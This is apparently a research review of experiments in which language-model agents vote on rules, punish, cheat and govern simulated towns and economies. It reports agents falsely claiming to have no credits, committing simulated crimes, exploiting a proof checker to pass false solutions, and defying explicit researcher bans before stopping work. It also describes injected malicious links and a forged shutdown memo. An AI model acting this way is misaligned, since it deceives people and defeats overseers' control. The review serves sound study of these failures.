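The finding from these 30 games is somewhat weaker than it looks. Only the ten public goods games had an action meant for punishment. Agents on the grid could attack each other, and traders could at most refuse to deal with someone. The published breakdown also lists only adopted rules and omits another 30 voting games from the tests with different multipliers. Still, the players in the public goods games had read in their instructions that they could punish, and none of the ten groups adopted a rule about punishment.

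Of the 30 voted constitutions, 29 contain penalties. One reduces a member's share of resources by 10%, and another includes a threat to eliminate poor performers. But the agents never required any member to spend tokens on carrying out a penalty, and wrote as if some authority would do it. Reluctance to sanction members is a poor explanation for this omission, given these penalties and the missing tokens, which show that the agents also punished each other during play. They had a selfish reason to do so, since spending 1 token to take 3 from a rival improves the punisher's rank before the next elimination.

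Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS-120B learned to write conciliatory rules during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model wrote the imposed constitution, including its punishment rule. But it wrote that constitution under different instructions. For the search, the model read a description of the punishment action, a worked example of why free-riding is advantageous, and the formula it had to maximize. The instructions for evaluating drafts also included the question of whether punishment was "strategic rather than wasteful". The printed instructions for proposing and voting don't mention punishment. They include questions about whether any rules are unhelpful, what explains the eliminations, and how to balance survival and productivity. A model may well respond to such questions with conciliatory rules.

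The search also had far more opportunity to learn. It scored each draft over a complete game, while the voters in a 40-round game had only four votes and never saw how the same game would have gone under other rules.

Studies of human groups also give reason to doubt that self-government itself was the obstacle. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose to move to groups that used sanctions, and a study by Markussen and colleagues of how groups vote on adopting sanctions.

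The easiest way to test the role of the instructions would be to include punishment among the options agents vote on. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of social tests for language models, includes a task in which five agents vote on a minimum contribution and on whether each token spent on punishment should take 0, 1 or 2 tokens from the target. If GPT-OSS-120B agents regularly voted for 2, that would suggest the earlier groups had overlooked punishment rather than objected to it. Testing other models would be just as useful, since all the evidence on the missing rule comes from one model in groups of six.

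### Laws that take effect by themselves

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had agents write their laws as short computer programs, so that the penalties they voted for would be enforced. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish a round to survive. They can propose a law that limits catches, fines an agent, moves resources or expels a member. Before the vote, a checker tests the law on a copy of the lake and reports the effects to the voters. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs in every later round. Rehm tested eight models from four providers.

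When the lake had plenty of fish, self-government seemed to help. The share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Only one group with laws lasted without starvation, compared with none of the 40 groups without laws.

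These agents did propose harsh measures. Bills to expel a named member made up 16.9% of all proposals, more than any other kind except catch limits and welfare. But only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. This gives some support to the idea that self-governing groups are reluctant to act against their members, though these agents were reluctant only when voting, not when proposing bills. Voting against expulsion isn't quite the same as refusing to punish, because an agent could be expelled without having broken any rule. When Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation and a prior warning, approval for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points.

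The reluctance also depended on what the ballot showed. Rehm took one real law and varied when its expulsion would take effect. When the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when it would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so failure to notice it doesn't fully explain the higher approval. Showing voters the full code instead of a summary lowered approval for both versions, but the delayed version still received more support.

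Adding one sentence to the ballot could have an even larger effect. On the harshest lake, agents voted for their own expulsion 91% of the time when the sentence was about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% when it was about self-interest. Whoever writes the ballot therefore has a good deal of control over which laws pass, even if the agents write every law themselves.

Rehm also tried three changes to the harshest version. Allowing one agent to pass laws without a vote raised the share of groups that lasted without starvation to 15.0%, which was not a significant improvement. Letting the agents reason at length before they proposed and voted raised it to 27.5%, and so did giving the group a common reserve of 100 units at the start. The two changes that helped led to different principles. All 11 groups that lasted after reasoning at length did so by expelling members. With the reserve,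 agents hardly ever proposed expulsion, and ten of the 11 groups that lasted kept all five members by voting to share what they had.

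## Whether agents keep and enforce the rules they have

Suppose the robots in the retirement village vote never to repeat what residents tell them in private. The residents benefit only if the robots keep the rule even when breaking it would help them do their work, and if a robot that breaks it faces consequences. Several recent experiments gave agents rules, ways to break them and reasons to do so.

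### Five towns with the same laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. In four of the towns, all the agents used the same model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. Everything else was the same, including the agents' roles and a starting constitution of five articles.

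Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also steal up to ten credits from another agent, punch other agents or set fire to buildings, although the software labels all three as crimes. Any agent can propose a law at the town hall. If 70% of the agents support it, an administrator program carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution or removing an agent.

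The crime totals in this table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's summary of the study, and count completed punches, thefts and arsons.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |

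The Claude agents ratified a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction. They voted 332 times on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they cast no votes and died because they did not do what they needed to survive.

The Gemini town is the clearest example of agents making laws but not keeping them. Its agents added 12 articles to their constitution while committing about 45 crimes a day. The crimes included 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*.

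Emergence AI, which ran the study, sells agent systems to businesses, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, has used the results to argue that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification. The company ran each town several times and published one run that it considers representative. It reports that the general pattern was the same each time but the numbers varied, and it makes no causal claims about the models. It has released its prompts and logs, so others can check some of its conclusions.

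Akkil and colleagues observe that the towns' crime records diverged within the first week, and suggest that early monitoring could predict how a group will turn out. They haven't tested this on new runs. A week of monitoring would also have been too long for the Grok town, where all the agents had died by then.

### Conflicting instructions

The crime totals are not a reliable measure of how much each model respects the law, because the agents' instructions conflicted. Each agent needed energy and "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence before adding that physical violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to manufacture conflict, with physical confrontations as one suggested method, and the intelligence specialist had instructions to "take what you can".

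Akkil and colleagues gave the agents tools for committing crimes in order to create moral dilemmas. An agent that punched someone may have been playing its role rather than ignoring the rules. The Claude agents had the same roles and punched nobody, so the models differ, partly in how they resolve contradictory instructions. Clearer instructions might greatly reduce crime by the other models.

The study is also unclear about whether its rules prohibited deception. Akkil and colleagues write that they did, but the prohibitions they print cover only violence, theft and arson. Elsewhere they class deception among acts that break no explicit rule.

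The Claude agents had a perfect record on the stated prohibitions but did worst on honesty. Some of them announced that they had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, while the town's ledger showed that they had unspent credits. The researchers confirmed 18 such claims in the Claude town, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These totals are an imperfect comparison because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and because the Grok town lasted only about four days. Its rate of roughly one false claim a day was close to the Claude town's.

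Agents rarely completed private bargains with each other. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. One was an exchange of votes in the Grok town, and the other was a payment in the mixed town that the recipient refunded. No bribe to harm a third party succeeded, because the money never arrived, or the recipient returned it or voted the other way.

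### Well-behaved models in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

The Claude result got the most attention. Emergence AI wrote that Claude agents had adopted coercive tactics when grouped with agents running on other models, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The news site SAN went further, reporting that Claude had begun stealing energy to survive.

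According to the action log, Claude's rate comes from three violations, all by one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, after nobody else had stopped Flora, Kade threatened it and stole credits from it twice. Akkil and colleagues describe this as retaliation. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rules.

Kade's record is also too short to show much of a change. It committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At its mixed-town rate, it would have had about a 26% chance of committing none in the Claude town. The three violations were more or less one episode, and counting them that way makes the chance higher. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no violations, which strengthens the contrast, but no neighbour burned down any of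 their homes.

The change in Grok's behaviour is much harder to attribute to chance. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed ten violations in 2,277 actions, compared with the roughly 105 they would have committed at the Grok town's rate. Akkil and colleagues think the more law-abiding majority restrained them.

Alternatively, they may have met less provocation. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim punched back at once, and threats and a theft followed within 90 minutes. Such a chain may die out when the victim runs on a model that seldom hits back. An agent that has adopted its neighbours' norm might keep it when attacked, whereas one that merely lacked provocation would not. Staging an attack on a Grok agent in a peaceful town would therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

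Sharing a model did not make agents behave alike either. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the researchers' breakdown, and the third committed only three. The total of 237 does not match the 352 in the company's summary, and the paper lists 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another. The difference between these two agents and the rest is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact rates may be wrong.

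### Punishing an offender who can vote

The agents in the mixed town eventually used the law against Flora and Mira. SAN reports that five agents voted on an "Agent Removal Act", which needed four votes to pass and would permanently delete both of them. Flora voted against it, but Mira voted for it, and the company confirms that Mira's vote was decisive.

This case shows a flaw in the town's rules, though the press covered it as a story about a machine choosing to end its own existence. With five voters, a 70% threshold requires four votes, so the two accused could together have blocked the act by voting against it. In a full town of ten, any four agents could block every penalty against one of them. The high threshold protects the constitution from hasty changes, but the designers also applied it to punishment. They could have set a lower threshold for penalties or barred the accused from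 voting.

Crime in the mixed town later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI's summary links the plateau to the deaths of seven agents. If Flora and Mira were no longer in the town, their absence alone could explain most of the plateau.

### Eight towns under attack

Emergence AI released a second version of the experiment in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes seven identical towns, while the business magazine Inc. Russia lists seven towns with one model each and an eighth with several. Bloomberg probably left out the mixed town. The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, Mistral's Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek's v4 Pro.

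As before, the agents could amend their constitution if 70% of those still alive agreed. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. This time the company ran each town only once, and it warns that the results show what can happen but not how often. But the Grok town died out on the fourth day, as in the first version, even though it used a newer model.

Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents messages with a link to a malicious page, first as a stranger and then posing as another resident. In a third wave of attacks, they put harmful instructions in the message itself. In all seven surviving towns, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some kept interacting with the malicious material anyway, and a few saved it in their long-term memory as useful technical information. One tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended.

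Chopra and Singh's distinction between what agents ought to do and what they normally do fits this case. The agents apparently all understood the rule expressed in the warnings, but some of them then did not follow it. The memory system may have made this worse, because an agent that stores a malicious link without the warning may later find what looks like an ordinary note. A designer could test this by making the software save warnings together with the material they refer to.

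On the tenth day, every agent received a memo forged in the name of the town's administrator, claiming that humans were preparing a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. In every town, agents started to act on the claim before anyone checked it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed an act to preserve its legacy, and over the next five days it adopted several more constitutional amendments, one of which abolished the central bank. Some DeepSeek agents checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. The Claude agents took two days to issue a correction.

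The amendment rule did not prevent this. A 70% threshold can stop a minority from changing the constitution, but it does not protect against the same false memo reaching every voter at once. A mandatory delay between a proposal and its vote might have helped in the DeepSeek town, where the correction came the same day, but the Claude town would have needed a delay of more than two days.

The Claude agents also showed that a group can keep its own agreements better than rules imposed on it. While analysing their economy, they concluded that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. The agents kept this shared goal through four rounds of restrictions from the researchers, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers closed off the contact, the agents decided further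 work was pointless and took a collective "vow of silence". Messages between them fell by about 81%, although they had instructions to keep working.

In the first version, the Claude town had looked the easiest to govern. The second version used a different model and different circumstances, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a group's lack of crime gives a designer little reason to expect it to obey when it has settled on its own purpose.

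Living with agents from other models again seems to have restrained some agents. Agents from certain models had committed dozens or hundreds of harmful acts a day in their own towns, but almost stopped in the mixed town. The worst offenders in the first mixed town were two Gemini agents, whereas in the second, Grok agents turned to violent or illegal acts more often than the rest, so someone who had used the first town's results to decide which model to exclude would have chosen the wrong one.

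### Sharing a lake

So much happens in a simulated town that it is hard to tell why an agent broke a rule. Experiments with a shared resource isolate the temptation to overuse it. The best known is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its fishing scenario, language-model agents share a lake, discuss how much to catch, and lose all the fish if they catch too many.

In the version that Rehm later used, the lake holds up to 100 fish, and the fish left after each round double before the next. Five agents can catch ten each indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each catches 12 instead, 40 remain and grow to 80. After the second round, 20 remain and grow to 40, so the agents empty the lake in the third round when they try to catch 60. If only one agent takes 12 and the others take ten, the damage is much smaller, because 48 fish remain and grow to 96.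 That agent keeps both extra fish, while all five share the loss.

Piatti and colleagues found that agents cooperated better when told what would happen if everyone fished above a certain amount. This helps agents that overfish because they haven't thought through the consequences, but it gives no direct reason for restraint to an agent that already understands them and expects the others to hold back.

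Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, made the task harder by not telling agents how their actions affect their income. They have to work this out from their own results and from what happens to others. In each round, agents choose how much effort to put into harvesting and may pay to punish another agent. Each agent then proposes a norm in ordinary language, and they vote on the proposals. The software announces the winning norm, but the agents judge whether anyone has broken it.

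The researchers first tested their model with ten simple programs instead of language models. Cooperation faded once they switched off punishment in round 15. The programs sometimes copy the strategy of a richer neighbour, with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−δd)),

where d is how much more the neighbour has been earning and δ is how strongly such differences count. With δ = 1, a program copies a neighbour that is 2 units ahead 88% of the time, and one that is 2 units behind 12% of the time. If overfishing pays, imitation therefore spreads it, and if punishment makes it unprofitable, imitation spreads restraint.

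Whether it pays depends on how often violators get caught. Each program picks one of the other nine at random, inspects it with probability m and punishes a violation with probability p. The chance that at least one of the nine punishes a given violator is

1 − (1 − mp/9)⁹.

If m and p are both 0.5, the chance that a violator is punished is about 22%, so the penalty must be roughly 4.5 times the gain from overfishing to make the rule worth obeying. If every program always inspects and always punishes, the chance rises only to 65%, because in the other 35% of rounds no program picks the violator to inspect. A designer could improve compliance without harsher penalties by coordinating the inspections so that every agent gets checked.

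Gupta and colleagues then compared societies of different language models in rich and poor environments, with altruistic or selfish starting strategies. The models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation and in the norms they formed. So a designer influences the norm by choosing the model, even if the agents write the norm and vote on it themselves. Enforcement also depends on the agents' judgment. An agent deciding how much to catch could interpret a norm such as "fish moderately" differently from the neighbour deciding whether to punish it.

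### Laws that execute themselves

The laws in Rehm's experiment did not have that ambiguity because they were programs that the software ran automatically, so nobody had to interpret them or volunteer to punish violators.

This means that laws are applied once they pass, but the groups still fished too much. Agents proposed 2,171 laws in the main experiment and enacted 531. Rehm's measure of overshoot hardly changed when groups could make laws, going from 20.8% to 19.8% on the plentiful lake and from 54.4% to 57.7% on the harshest. On a lake whose average supply just covered the agents' needs, 5% of groups lasted without starvation, with or without laws.

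Agents were still reluctant to accept their own rules when those rules applied to them. They often wrote impersonal rules for removing members, and a preview on the ballot then showed whom each rule applied to. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for a rule they had written if it applied to them than if it applied to another agent. For Qwen 3.5 122B, support fell from 85% to 3%. Without automatic execution, some of these agents might have voted for the rule and resisted when it was enforced against them, instead of withholding their votes.

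Some rules were not put to this test, because voters were more willing to approve a removal that was set for the future and named nobody. When such a removal falls due, the software carries it out without another vote. Agents are therefore bound by a rule that many of them might have rejected when it was applied. This can be an advantage, since a group in a crisis may be unable to agree on anything, but it also means that a vote for the rule is weak evidence that members accept its consequences.

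The timing of the first removal may also matter. All seven groups that first removed a member by round three lasted to the end without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. Rehm treats this as only suggestive, because groups that legislated early may have been healthier to begin with.

Akkil and colleagues would go further and have the software block forbidden actions. This would have worked for arson, since the agents could burn buildings only because the researchers had given them a tool for it, but the researchers could then not have studied whether agents chose to commit arson. Blocking is much less suitable for rules about honesty. In the first mixed town, a language model flagged 28 messages as deceptive, but the researchers could confirm only 12. Some of the others were true reports of thefts or fires that the model had mistaken for lies.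 A program that automatically fined every flagged agent would have punished some agents for truthfully reporting crimes.

The same limit applies in the retirement village. Software could easily stop a companion robot from sending recordings to another firm, but it would have more trouble detecting when the robot reveals a confidence by asking a well-chosen question.

### Cheating and objecting among a hundred agents

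*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 problems that required proving mathematical statements. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. They were instructed to write genuine proofs and not to cheat.

The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one found a flaw in the automatic checker that let it pass off false solutions as proofs. Over about 27 minutes, the method spread and agents used it to claim all 34 remaining problems.

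| What the agents did | Share of the agents |
|---|---|
| Exploited the weakness | 9% |
| Followed the rule at first, then exploited the weakness | 5% |
| Reported or opposed the cheating | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

Among the agents that knew about the weakness, objectors outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14, but this did not protect any problem from cheating. In the naming game, a minority has to convert the others to change the outcome. Here, an accepted solution closed a problem to everyone, so the 14 cheats could finish the list while most of the group still followed the rule.

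The system also made it easier for cheating to spread. Every accepted solution automatically went into the shared library, where other agents could study it. Some recorded the method in their notes, and some passed it on in private messages. Honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on, and as fewer problems remained, there was more pressure to claim one quickly. Agents that took up cheating began to treat whatever the checker accepted as the real rule, instead of their written instructions.

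Agents' objections often began with what they found in the same library. One agent lost a difficult problem, looked up the winning solution and found the trick. It warned others privately, filed formal reports and stopped working until somebody restored the system's integrity. Another raised the matter on the public board, confirmed the weakness with its own test, then filed a report and left. Others called for the cheating agents to lose their credit and for the problems to be reopened. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. Several also proposed sensible repairs to the checker.

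The objectors had no way to enforce the rule. They could not withdraw a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in. An agent that cheated successfully won a problem, while objectors won nothing for the time they spent on warnings. Objectors who stopped work in protest also left fewer honest agents competing for the remaining problems.

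It would have been hard to predict which agents would cheat, because they all used the same model and had the same rule. The pattern suggests that what an agent happened to see and what it had just lost had some effect on whether it cheated. Kumari describes only one run, so the shares could be quite different in another.

Cutting off communication would have slowed both the cheating and the warnings, which travelled through the same channels. The researchers recommend keeping such channels open and having someone monitor them. Changing the reward would probably have helped too. If an accepted proof had stayed provisional for an hour, the objectors would have had time to challenge it, and a quick false proof would have been worth less.

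Giving agents the power to punish each other is riskier. In Emergence AI's second experiment, according to Barkley, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Letting agents suspend a suspicious proof until an independent check is finished would do less damage, because a mistaken suspension could be reversed.

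## Principles designed to survive competition between agents

In the mathematics experiment, the cheats got ahead of the objectors because cheating was faster. If successful agents also multiply, those held back by a rule spread more slowly than those without it, so the rule can die out even if no agent that holds it ever breaks it. Nallur and Collier worried that their tournament might select a code that people find unacceptable but that newcomers cannot displace. In *Interactive Alignment*, the Princeton economist Chassang (2026) asks whether designers can make a code that benefits people equally hard to displace.

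### A farming game

Chassang imagines a future in which AI agents make nearly all economic decisions. People wrote the agents' first constitutions but have no control over them any more. Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops, and it needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer. A round has three steps:

1. Each agent plants its crop. In the mathematical version, every farm harvests one unit.
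2. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm. Both agents read each other's constitution and accept or refuse to trade. If both accept, each gets as much beer as it harvested. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each agent divides its beer between humans, who drink it, and the expansion of its own business.

Some farms then die, and new ones take their place. The more beer an agent has put into expansion, the better its chance of acquiring a new farm, which inherits the agent's constitution. An agent gains nothing from the beer it gives people to drink.

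An agent chooses the share s for humans that maximizes log(1 − s) + a log s, where a is the weight it puts on humans. At the maximum, a/s = 1/(1 − s), so

s = a/(1 + a).

An agent that puts weight a on humans keeps 1/(1 + a) of what it has and gives away the rest. Compared with an agent that keeps everything (a = 0), it grows half as fast when a = 1 and a quarter as fast when a = 3.

### How fast generosity disappears

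The effect is easiest to calculate if the whole population turns over every round. Suppose 99% of the agents are altruists that give half their beer to humans and trade with anyone, and 1% are selfish agents that give nothing. All of them trade, but the selfish ones invest twice as much, so the ratio of selfish agents to altruists doubles each round. It starts at 1:99 and reaches 128:99 after seven rounds, when the selfish agents are in the majority. If the altruists gave away only a tenth of their beer, the selfish agents would take 44 rounds to become the majority.

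The altruists could protect themselves by becoming what Chassang calls altruistic enforcers, which trade only with agents that share. If a fraction u of the population is selfish, an enforcer finds an acceptable partner with probability 1 − u and invests half its beer, so it invests (1 − u)/2 on average. A selfish agent can trade only with other selfish agents, so it invests u on average. The selfish agents increase their share of the population only if u > (1 − u)/2, which means u > 1/3.

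The table shows the percentage of selfish agents after each round.

| Round | Altruists, 1% selfish at the start | Enforcers, 30% selfish at the start | Enforcers, 40% selfish at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 26.9% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 21.3% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 12.7% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 4.1% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 0.4% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 56.4% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

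Refusing to trade is a form of costly punishment, because the agent that refuses also goes without beer. The one-third threshold is much like the tipping point for a committed minority, except that selfish agents win by multiplying and don't have to convert anyone.

Altruistic enforcement is harder among AI agents than in human societies. In Boyd and colleagues' account of human altruism, groups that punish selfish members can outgrow other groups, because cooperation makes the whole group stronger. But sharing beer with humans makes a group of agents grow more slowly, even if every member does it.

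### Rules about other agents' rules

Altruistic enforcers can repel selfish agents, but they can't repel altruists that have dropped the trading rule and would trade with anyone. When no agents are selfish, these altruists make the same trades as enforcers, so selection doesn't remove them and their number can drift upwards. Selfish newcomers can trade with them, and once these altruists make up more than half the population, a selfish newcomer invests more than an enforcer does.

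The designer could add a second-order rule to trade only with agents that trade only with sharers. This would exclude the lax altruists, but then no rule would exclude agents that dropped the second-order rule. Chassang proves that the problem remains however many such rules the designer adds. An agent can drop the highest rule without losing any partners, because no other rule requires it. Once enough agents have done so, too few remain to enforce the next rule down. The proof shows only that selection never removes the agents that drop rules, not that they take over. That makes the population unstable by his definition, under which a stable population must return to its original state after any small invasion.

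His solution is a rule that covers itself. Recursive enforcers trade only with agents that have all the same rules, including this one. An agent that drops any rule, even the trading rule, can then trade only with other deserters. As long as deserters make up less than a third of the population, they grow more slowly than the enforcers and disappear, so recursive enforcement is evolutionarily stable. The self-reference avoids an endless series of checks, as it does for programs that read each other's code.

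But an entirely selfish population is evolutionarily stable too. A lone enforcer who joins it refuses every trade and gets no beer, and a lone altruist grows at half the speed of its neighbours. Which population lasts depends on where the agents start and on chance.

Strict enforcement also makes recovery difficult. If enforcers fall to 10% of the population, an enforcer finds an acceptable partner one time in ten and then gives away half its beer, so it invests 0.05 on average. A selfish agent invests 0.9, or 18 times as much. If the enforcers traded with everyone instead, each would invest 0.5 and each selfish agent 1, only twice as much. Recursive enforcement therefore collapses steeply once it starts to fail, because the refusals that protect enforcers when they are a majority leave them with little to invest when they are a minority.

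### One invasion or many

The stability described so far is deterministic. It means that a very large population returns to its earlier state after a single small invasion. Stochastic stability applies to a finite population in which newcomers keep appearing and luck affects who gets the new farms. It describes where the population spends most of its time over the very long run, when newcomers are rare. A population can repel every small invasion and still not be stochastically stable, because a run of bad luck will eventually carry it past the threshold.

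Recursive enforcers fail it. Selfish agents have to exceed only a third of the population to take over, whereas enforcers have to exceed two thirds to win it back. For a population of N farms in which one farm changes hands at a time, Chassang calculates the chance that a single newcomer's type eventually takes over:

- a selfish newcomer among enforcers: 1/(2 − s)^(N − 1)
- an enforcer among selfish agents: ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N − 1)

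When enforcers give away half and there are ten farms, these chances are 2.6% and 0.005%. The population is therefore 512 times as likely to turn selfish as to turn back, and this ratio doubles with each additional farm. In the long run, the ten-farm population consists entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

This calculation assumes that selfish agents turn into enforcers as often as enforcers turn selfish. Chassang considers that optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

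### Sharing only from a majority

The enforcers' weakness is that they keep making sacrifices when there are too few of them to sustain it. A pragmatic enforcer adjusts its behaviour to the share of the population that is also pragmatic. The table uses two of the thresholds from Chassang's calculations, 50% and 85%, with a maximum gift of half the beer. The last column compares the average investment of a pragmatic and a selfish agent at one point in each range.

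| Share of agents that are pragmatic | Whom they trade with | What they give humans | Pragmatic and selfish investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | anyone | nothing | 1 and 1 (at any share) |
| 50% to 85% | each other | nothing | 0.7 and 0.3 (at 70%) |
| 85% or more | each other | up to half | at least 0.45 and 0.1 (at 90%) |

Pragmatic agents never grow more slowly than selfish ones, provided they don't start sharing before they make up 1/(2 − s) of the population, or two thirds if they give away half. Chassang proves that if they meet this condition and mutations are rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic agents at least half the time. With ten farms and these thresholds, his formulas give over 98%. A single pragmatic newcomer would take over a selfish population about 14% of the time, compared with 0.005% for an unconditional enforcer.

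### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang tested these ideas in simulations where OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. He ran ten simulations for each of four starting constitutions. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. In each round, 40 farms died and others replaced them.

Every constitution included an instruction to avoid rotten seeds, which produce nothing. The altruists, enforcers and recursive enforcers also had instructions to return at least 50% of their beer to humans. Both kinds of enforcer rejected partners that did not commit to returning at least 40%, and the recursive enforcers also rejected partners that were not selective about their own partners.

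The pragmatic agents gave humans at least 50% if their trading partner was committed to sharing, and 30% otherwise. If the population had returned more than 40% of its beer in the previous round, the pragmatic agents applied all the recursive enforcers' restrictions. Otherwise they accepted any partner that gave humans something.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
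|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Recursive enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

The ranking is what the theory would suggest, but recursive enforcement was disappointing. Recursive enforcers gave humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, although the difference just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059). But they rejected so many trades that they produced much less beer, so humans ended up with about the same amount as they did with ordinary enforcers. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about a quarter more beer than either, with p-values of around 0.05.

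Deterministic theory wrongly predicts that recursive enforcers keep sharing. Over the last 20 rounds, the average share for humans was only about 6% across the first three groups. The pragmatic agents stayed ahead of both kinds of enforcer, but they also gave less over time. The constitution in the theorem gives humans nothing when pragmatic agents are in a minority, whereas the simulated pragmatic agents always gave something. Selfish agents could therefore outgrow them, and the proof doesn't cover the simulated agents.

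Simulations with other models gave similar results. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, also in ten runs per constitution, the shares for humans were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%, in the same order as in the table. In single runs with GPT-5-mini under two versions of the revision process, pragmatic enforcers also gave humans the largest share. Ordinary enforcers gave humans a larger share than recursive ones in one of the two versions, so the benefit of recursive enforcement is less certain. Both models were worse at interpreting their partners' constitutions, so the software summarized the relevant rules for them.

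In one of the GPT-5-mini runs, the pragmatic agents' restrictions switched on and off, trades failed in waves, and the supply of beer to humans rose and fell with them. Chassang suggests that savings might help. An average over ten runs could hide such swings if they happened at different times in each run. People who depended on the supply would care about the lean periods as well as the total.

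### How the constitutions drifted

Stochastic stability doesn't explain why the recursive enforcers failed within 100 rounds. If a population of 100 gives away half its beer, the formula puts the chance that a single selfish newcomer takes over at about 4 in 10^18. But the model assumes that mutations are rare, and they were common in the simulations.

An agent's constitution was also its only memory. It could hold at most ten principles, and agents used it to record which seeds gave good harvests. At the end of each round, each farm had a 25% chance that the language model would rewrite one of its ten possible principles from scratch, based only on that round's events. Every agent then revised its whole constitution, with instructions to keep existing information and add new observations.

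Rewriting alone gives each principle a 2.5% chance of being replaced per round. Over 100 rounds, a line of farms that passed on its constitution would have about a 92% chance of losing its original sharing rule. The trading rules were equally likely to be replaced, so rewriting not only produced less generous agents but also weakened the other agents' ability to exclude them.

Few constitutions became purely selfish. Agents usually weakened the commitment to humans, attached conditions to it, or displaced it with advice about growth and seeds. They kept rejecting trades for longer than they kept sharing. Late in the simulations, they still turned down many partners but gave people very little, so the enforcement left people worse off and no longer protected them.

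Other experiments have found similar drift in agents that learn from their own experience. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially aligned models became unaligned when they could adapt their strategies, and that deviant behaviour spread between agents by imitation. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models that never behaved unsafely in a test without memory sometimes did once they had a memory of past successes and failures. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing removes details until a memory no longer matches the original facts, and proposes measuring this drift by comparing the memory with a reference record.

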